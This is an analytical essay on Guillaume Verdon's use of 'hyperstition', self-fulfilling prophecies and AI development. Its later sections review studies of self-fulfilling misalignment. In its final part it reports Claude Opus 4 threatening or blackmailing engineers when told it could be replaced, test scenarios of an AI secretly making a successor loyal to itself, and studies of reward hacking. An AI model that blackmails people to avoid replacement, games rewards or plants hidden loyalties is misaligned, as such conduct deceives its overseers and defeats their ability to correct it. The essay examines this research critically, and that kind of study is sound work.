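In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and founded the company Extropic to build a new kind of AI hardware. In an interview that month on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he recalled that around the start of 2022 pessimism about technology was spreading because algorithms amplified it. He called this doom mindset "hyperstitious", meaning that people who expect a bad future help to produce it. He believed optimism worked the same way, so he felt a responsibility to "engineer a movement of viral optimism".

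That is recognisably the CCRU's word. Verdon most likely picked it up from Land's work, which he knew by July 2022, or from Land's readers, who were active on the same part of Twitter. Avanessian and Hennig, on the opposite political side, had already divided hyperstitions into those that spread fear and those that build confidence. Verdon makes much the same division, but there is no sign that he had read them.

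Verdon used the word far more in 2026, when he spoke to the physicist Steve Hsu and two documentary makers at Manifest, a conference in Berkeley, for the Manifold episode *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. Hsu had recently met Land in Shanghai and discussed the meeting in another episode, *China, Acceleration, and Nick Land*. Verdon calls himself "Landian" because he believes capitalism is literally equivalent to an artificial intelligence algorithm. But when he says that "we tend to hyperstition the outcomes we think about," he draws on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference, in which a brain predicts what will happen and also acts to make the world match its predictions.

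He applies the verb to at least four different processes in the Manifold interview:

- **Research choices.** People obsessed with dangerous viruses study how to make them, and one escapes from a laboratory. He says the same of an AI company that trains a model for cyberattack and then gets into trouble with the government over it.
- **Provocation.** Today's AI systems have little interest in their own survival, he says. If that changes, humans who want to unplug them and bomb data centres will give them a reason to fight, and so bring about "a war between man and machine".
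- **Recruitment.** People who feared human-level AI described it so vividly that company leaders saw a product worth building. The leaders then hired the believers to build it.
- **Motivation.** He talked about having more influence over the world, began to act accordingly, and got it. He says he could not have started his company without being a "slightly insane optimist".

Whether any of this happens, and how often, is an empirical question. But Verdon uses "hyperstition" more broadly than the CCRU, which meant a fiction that people act out. He applies it to almost any result of thinking about something. In his example of researchers who let a virus escape, attention made an accident more likely, but the researchers need not have believed that the virus would escape, and they may have been studying it to prevent an epidemic.

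Verdon also uses hyperstition to assign blame. The CCRU talked about it mostly to explain how stories acquire power. Verdon tells people who warn about AI that their warnings are part of the danger, and that doom would become much less likely if they stopped thinking about it. This makes it easy to dismiss a warning without asking whether it is correct. There is a precedent for the idea that fearing something can bring it about. In an essay in the Orphan Drift Archive, Carstens wrote that the hyperstitional infection "brings about that which is most feared". But Carstens was describing a culture out of control, and did not suggest that optimism would fix it.

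### From unbelief to belief

Verdon asks for commitment, whereas the CCRU recommended positive unbelief, which means using a story without committing to its truth. He told Fridman that people who believe in a better future, and in their own power to create it, make it more likely. The founding post describes e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". In 2026 Verdon advised an anxious young man to "get that doomerism out of your brain".

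Verdon's own belief is less straightforward. He told Manifold that Beff Jezos was an "instrumental character". Social media rewards extremes, so whatever his own opinion on AI safety, he chose the position furthest from the prevailing one to pull the debate towards the middle. He denies that this was play-acting, but it resembles what the CCRU recommended, because he picked a story for the effect it could have, while his followers are supposed to believe it. He is at least open about the method, and was already calling e/acc "a memetic warfare weapon of positivity" in early 2023.

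His claims about progress and belief are also in tension. He told Hsu that progress is inevitable and that nobody can stop it. If so, it hardly matters whether people are optimists or pessimists. But his use of "hyperstition" depends on beliefs changing what happens. He reconciles the two by saying that the universe settles the general direction while people affect how much suffering and oppression there is along the way. That position is consistent, but it conflicts with his warning in the same interview that a world government might stifle progress until an asteroid wipes everyone out. Williamson's charge of "inevitabilism" therefore fits only some of what he says.

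The promised future has also changed. The CCRU's fictions summoned the Old Ones, while Verdon promises longer lives, cheap intelligence for everybody and settlements on Mars. The difference is smaller than it first appears, because some of Verdon's statements are close to Land's idea of humans as incubators. His founding post professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and says that consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. As Beff Jezos, he wrote that e/acc was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us", a line that Reason quotes. But Verdon mostly expects people to merge with machines or live beside them, and he thinks they will enjoy it.

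### Two critics, and what Verdon can say to them

Colquhoun remains an accelerationist and dislikes e/acc for that reason. In the December 2023 Xenogothic post, Colquhoun calls it "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". Earlier accelerationists wanted to get beyond capitalism by pushing forward the desires it creates and cannot satisfy, an aim e/acc does not share. As evidence, Colquhoun quotes Garry Tan, a prominent start-up investor who had objected online to a video about accelerationism. Tan described himself as a moderate Democrat and e/acc as nonpartisan, with technological optimism at its core. Colquhoun took this as an admission that the criticism was right.

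Verdon would concede much of it too. "I think capitalism is the way," he told Fridman, and he told Hsu that markets turn greed into "emergent altruism". He does not want to get beyond capitalism, so he is not embarrassed that e/acc does not try to. But he would object to the word "rebranding". He presents e/acc as a moral theory derived from physics, which measures progress by the energy a civilisation captures and uses instead of by pleasure and pain. He says that complaining that this leaves humans out of the centre is like "yelling at Galileo". The comparison is poor, since Galileo was describing where the planets are and not what people should value. But Verdon is right that this is not ordinary market optimism, because most defenders of free markets assume that the customers will still be human.

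Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, thinks e/acc borrows from Land and from science fiction, and turns William Gibson's nightmare of corporations as living, thinking beings into a promise. His main objection is that accelerationists, like the Italian Futurists before them, make technology into a myth. The thermodynamic god is good evidence for this. He argues that once people see technology as a cosmic force, they stop asking who owns and controls it, and the only choice left is to merge with it.

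Verdon does have an answer on control, however, so it is unfair to say that e/acc ignores the question. Two years before Noys wrote, Verdon told Fridman that one of the biggest existential risks was that a handful of people might control AI, especially if large companies and the government did so jointly. He wants open-source models, competing laboratories and hardware that individuals can own, and by 2026 he was calling for a "Second Amendment" for AI computing power, after the American right to bear arms.

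Verdon's answer still leaves out most of what Noys means by control. Verdon trusts competition to keep power spread out, but he also told Fridman that Nvidia dominated AI chips, that one firm in Taiwan was their main manufacturer, and that another made the machines the factories depend on. His remedy was to invent a different kind of computer, which his own company is trying to sell. People who cannot build one have to hope that he or somebody like him succeeds, or turn to the governments he would rather keep out.

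## Can talk about AI's future bring it about?

On the ordinary reading of hyperstition, a forecast changes the future only through what people do after hearing it. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton described this mechanism in his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". He used the term for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His main example was a run on a healthy bank.

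Suppose that 100 depositors have each put £1 into a bank. The bank holds £20 in cash and has lent the other £80 to people who will repay in full, but not this week. A false rumour spreads that the bank is broke. If 15 depositors ask for their money, the bank pays them and the rumour fades. If 21 ask, the bank cannot pay the last of them and has to close, and everyone still waiting concludes that the rumour was right. Depositors do not have to believe the rumour to join the run. Someone who knows that the loans are sound but expects 20 others to panic has a good reason to withdraw before they do.

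A self-defeating prophecy prevents what it predicts. Suppose an inspector announces on Monday that the same bank will fail by Friday, and the central bank lends it £80 on Tuesday. The warning saves the depositors' money but makes the inspector look foolish. Y2K, the CCRU's favourite example, may have been a self-defeating prophecy, since programmers spent years repairing old software and very little broke on 1 January 2000. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 657*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz suggests that people treat more unwelcome predictions as "invitations for defiance".

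Both kinds fit one simple form. Let x be the share of people who act on a forecast, and p(x) the chance that it comes true. If p rises with x, the forecast is self-fulfilling, and if p falls, it is self-defeating. If p stays flat, as it does for an eclipse, talk makes no difference. In the bank run, p is 0 until x passes 20% and then jumps to 1. But people can act on the same forecast in opposite ways, as the depositors and the central bank did, so it helps to count them separately:

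p ≈ p₀ + ax − by

Here p₀ is the chance of the outcome if nobody reacts, x is now the share of people whose reaction makes it likelier, y is the share whose reaction makes it less likely, and a and b measure how much each group can do. Real cases have thresholds and are not this tidy. But in the formula's terms, Verdon has to show that ax is larger than by to support his claim that worrying about AI doom makes it likelier.

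### Hope, fear and money

Verdon told Manifold that steering collective beliefs is important because they direct money and talent, and so determine which technologies get built. This is plausible for AI, which costs a great deal to develop before it earns anything. He also said that former doomers write to tell him they have started companies instead of joining AI safety labs. But these people chose to write to him, so they may not be typical. Investors also believe in AI because they have seen it work, so it is hard to say how much of the boom is due to optimism.

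There is better evidence that fear has drawn people into building AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for two decades that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In February 2023 Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly human level). He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped the laboratory DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have wanted to provoke Yudkowsky, who wants the work stopped, but he was there when OpenAI began. One of the documentary makers who interviewed Verdon said that people at the Berkeley conference now admit, with regret, that they helped push AI forward.

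The same warnings have also led to calls for precautions. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In November Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" proposed letting governments block risky training. These are still proposals, and a laboratory can call for a slowdown while racing its rivals. But fear of AI, which helped to bring Altman into the business, is now among the reasons he gives for limiting AI development.

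### Verdon's examples

Recruitment is Verdon's best example, and Altman's tweet supports much of it, but not Verdon's further claim that the heads of the laboratories cynically used a "cult" to recruit clever staff. More importantly, Yudkowsky predicted both that people could build very powerful AI and that it would kill them. His warnings may have helped to fulfil the first prediction, which makes the second possible without making it true. The people he alarmed include some who work on preventing that outcome.

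The war that Verdon thinks people may provoke with the machines has not happened, so his example can only be judged by whether its mechanism is plausible. A system that wanted to survive would have a reason to resist even without an angry mob, because companies replace their models all the time. According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic found in pre-release tests that Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told it could be replaced.

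Verdon is probably right that a pessimist would not have started his company, but that doesn't mean optimism makes his new kind of computer work. Many founders were just as hopeful and failed, and they are seldom interviewed about it. His example of a virus that escapes because researchers were obsessed with it can't be checked, because he names neither the virus nor the laboratory.

Verdon also holds the same people responsible for two opposite futures. He told Manifold that, besides bringing about dangerous AI, some doomers seem to be trying to "hyperstition" the world of *Dune*, Frank Herbert's novel, in which humans have fought a holy war against thinking machines and banned them. If their warnings lead to a ban, they make an AI catastrophe less likely. Verdon could reply that the ban would be a catastrophe too, because it would need a world government with total control over computing.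 That is a serious political argument, but by making it he would concede that the warnings might work.

"The car goes where the eyes look", Verdon says. Drivers and motorcyclists do sometimes steer towards what they are staring at, but they also hit things they never saw. The formula allows for both, and Verdon offers no evidence that fixating on a danger causes more AI accidents than overlooking it.

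### Inevitable, but when?

Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that according to the laws of physics the future will be "better and grander statistically", and then added that "we can make it so". The best way to reconcile inevitable progress with the power of belief is to separate whether something happens from when. On Manifold, Verdon describes discovery as a Poisson process, in which breakthroughs arrive at random but at a steady average rate. The rate depends on how many intelligent minds are at work. If breakthroughs of some kind arrive at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one within T years is

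1 − e^(−λT)

Suppose, for illustration, that optimism attracts enough people to raise the rate λ from 0.02 to 0.10 per year. The chance of a breakthrough within 20 years rises from 33% to 86%. The chance within 200 years rises only from 98% to almost 100%. In this example, optimism has little effect on the long-run outcome, but it makes people alive today much more likely to see a breakthrough.

This works only if λ never falls to zero. Verdon's fear of a stifling world government implies that it could, so he should call progress very likely as long as civilisation survives and remains free to pursue it, rather than inevitable. The calculation also covers only whether a capability arrives, not whether people will be glad of it. If optimism brings powerful AI forward by decades, people will have less time to make it safe.

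Whether AI development is inevitable may matter less than whether people believe it is. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk, in an email later made public in court filings, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. A depositor who trusts the bank but expects a run reasons the same way. Each laboratory builds because it expects the others to, and if enough of them reason this way, nobody stops. Land and Verdon both tell people that the process cannot be halted, which may be their most self-fulfilling claim.

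### The route through training data

Text about AI can also affect AI more directly. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing (pretraining), then teach it to behave as a helpful assistant (post-training). Much of what people have written about AI describes machines that lie, seize power and refuse to be switched off. A model taught to be an AI assistant might draw on those descriptions and behave the same way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment (misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what people intended).

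In March 2024, before anyone had run a controlled test of this idea, Murray Shanahan had two long conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Shanahan and Singler (2024) examined them in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*. Late in the first, which ran to 43,000 words, Shanahan brought up the CCRU's term hyperstition, and the discussion turned into a role-play in which he told the model to "Dream yourself into existence". Shanahan and Singler suggest thinking of the model as playing a character, and they stress how much his prompts shaped that character. The model could not learn from the conversation while it was going on, but they point out that companies can use such conversations to train later models. A story about an AI might then help to form a real one. People who hope to align AI through hyperstition want to use this loop deliberately by giving models better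 characters to imitate.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each was trained on about 500 billion tokens, or word fragments, of web text, and then on another 50 billion of higher quality in a final stage called midtraining. One model got the ordinary text. For another, they used a keyword list to remove most discussion of AI, which discarded about 9% of the web documents. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AIs faced a difficult choice, behaving well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. These documents were written as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots.

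The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one acceptable action and one tempting but misaligned one. In one question, based on *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about AI escaping control, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover. They asked every question in eight formats and reversed the order of the answers in half of them.

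The figures show how often each model chose the misaligned action:

| Text about AI | Main questions, before post-training | Held-back questions, before post-training | Main questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad behaviour added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% |
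| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and the score also improved on the held-back questions. Post-training narrowed the gap between these two models from 36 percentage points to 22. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones.

The evidence that gloomy writing does harm is less consistent. Random answers would score 50%, and both the ordinary model and the one that read about bad behaviour throughout its training scored close to that. After post-training, the model that had read about bad behaviour did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the same kind of text only near the end of training, the score rose well above 50% and was still the worst of the five after post-training.

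The models were also small and far behind the best of 2026. They chose between two written options and did not have to act on them. Each training run was too expensive to repeat, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The post-training was simpler than at leading companies, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, not AI systems that deceive or seek power. Adding the good documents lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four points.

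In a smaller experiment relevant to the idea of fictions that make themselves real, Tice and colleagues tried long stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. An organisation called Hyperstition supplied stories for some of this work. The stories did much less good than the short documents about specific dilemmas, so simply adding admirable AI characters to fiction may not achieve much. Tice and colleagues think the stories may have helped less because so much of a story is plot and scenery, or because the documents resembled the test.

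### Does it hold up in larger models?

The closest thing to a replication is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), which used some of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 documents about good behaviour, another on the same number about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training, which might have hidden a difference between them.

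On the original questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the versions trained on good and bad behaviour mostly scored about the same. When the models carried out tasks that gave them chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding problems, all three had indistinguishable average scores. OpenAI acknowledges that more documents, different documents or earlier training might have worked better. But this test is more relevant to the systems people now use, and the effect largely disappeared.

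*Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) reports another negative result. A model that learns reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it, can start to misbehave more generally. The researchers trained a model with 70 billion parameters on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. This did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues had also failed to prevent a similar spread with their documents.

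In May 2026 Anthropic blamed Claude Opus 4's blackmail threats in a test on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and its researchers pointed to science fiction in particular, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The company knows its own training data, but its belief about the cause is weaker evidence than a comparison between models trained on different text. Anthropic also said that later models "never" blackmailed anyone in the test after it had trained them to react differently. If so, training can overcome whatever the models learned from such stories.

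The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, accepts in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that the effect can occur. But it argues that post-training matters much more, and that anything it writes is "a drop in the ocean" of text. The second point is hard to dispute for a single essay. The first is reassuring as long as post-training covers the situations a model will meet. One reader objected in the post's comments that a model in an unfamiliar situation may fall back on characters it learned in pretraining. None of the experiments so far settles whether this happens.

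### What e/acc can take from this

Text can influence a model through training without anyone believing it. Other language models wrote the nearly 15 million artificial documents that Tice and colleagues used, and no person could have read them all. In this respect, training is closer than a bank run to the CCRU's idea of fiction that makes itself real. The effect still depends on developers, who choose the text and decide whether to correct the results.

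Verdon can fairly say that descriptions of AI sometimes influence how AI behaves, and that good examples can help. But the experiments are about how models behave, so they don't show how fast anyone should build them or that faith in progress makes progress safe. They also count against his advice to stop thinking about doom. The documents that helped most show an AI resisting a temptation, and researchers drew those temptations from the writings of people who worry about AI. In OpenAI's conversation tests, even the version trained on stories of AI misbehaving did at least as well as the version trained on no extra documents.
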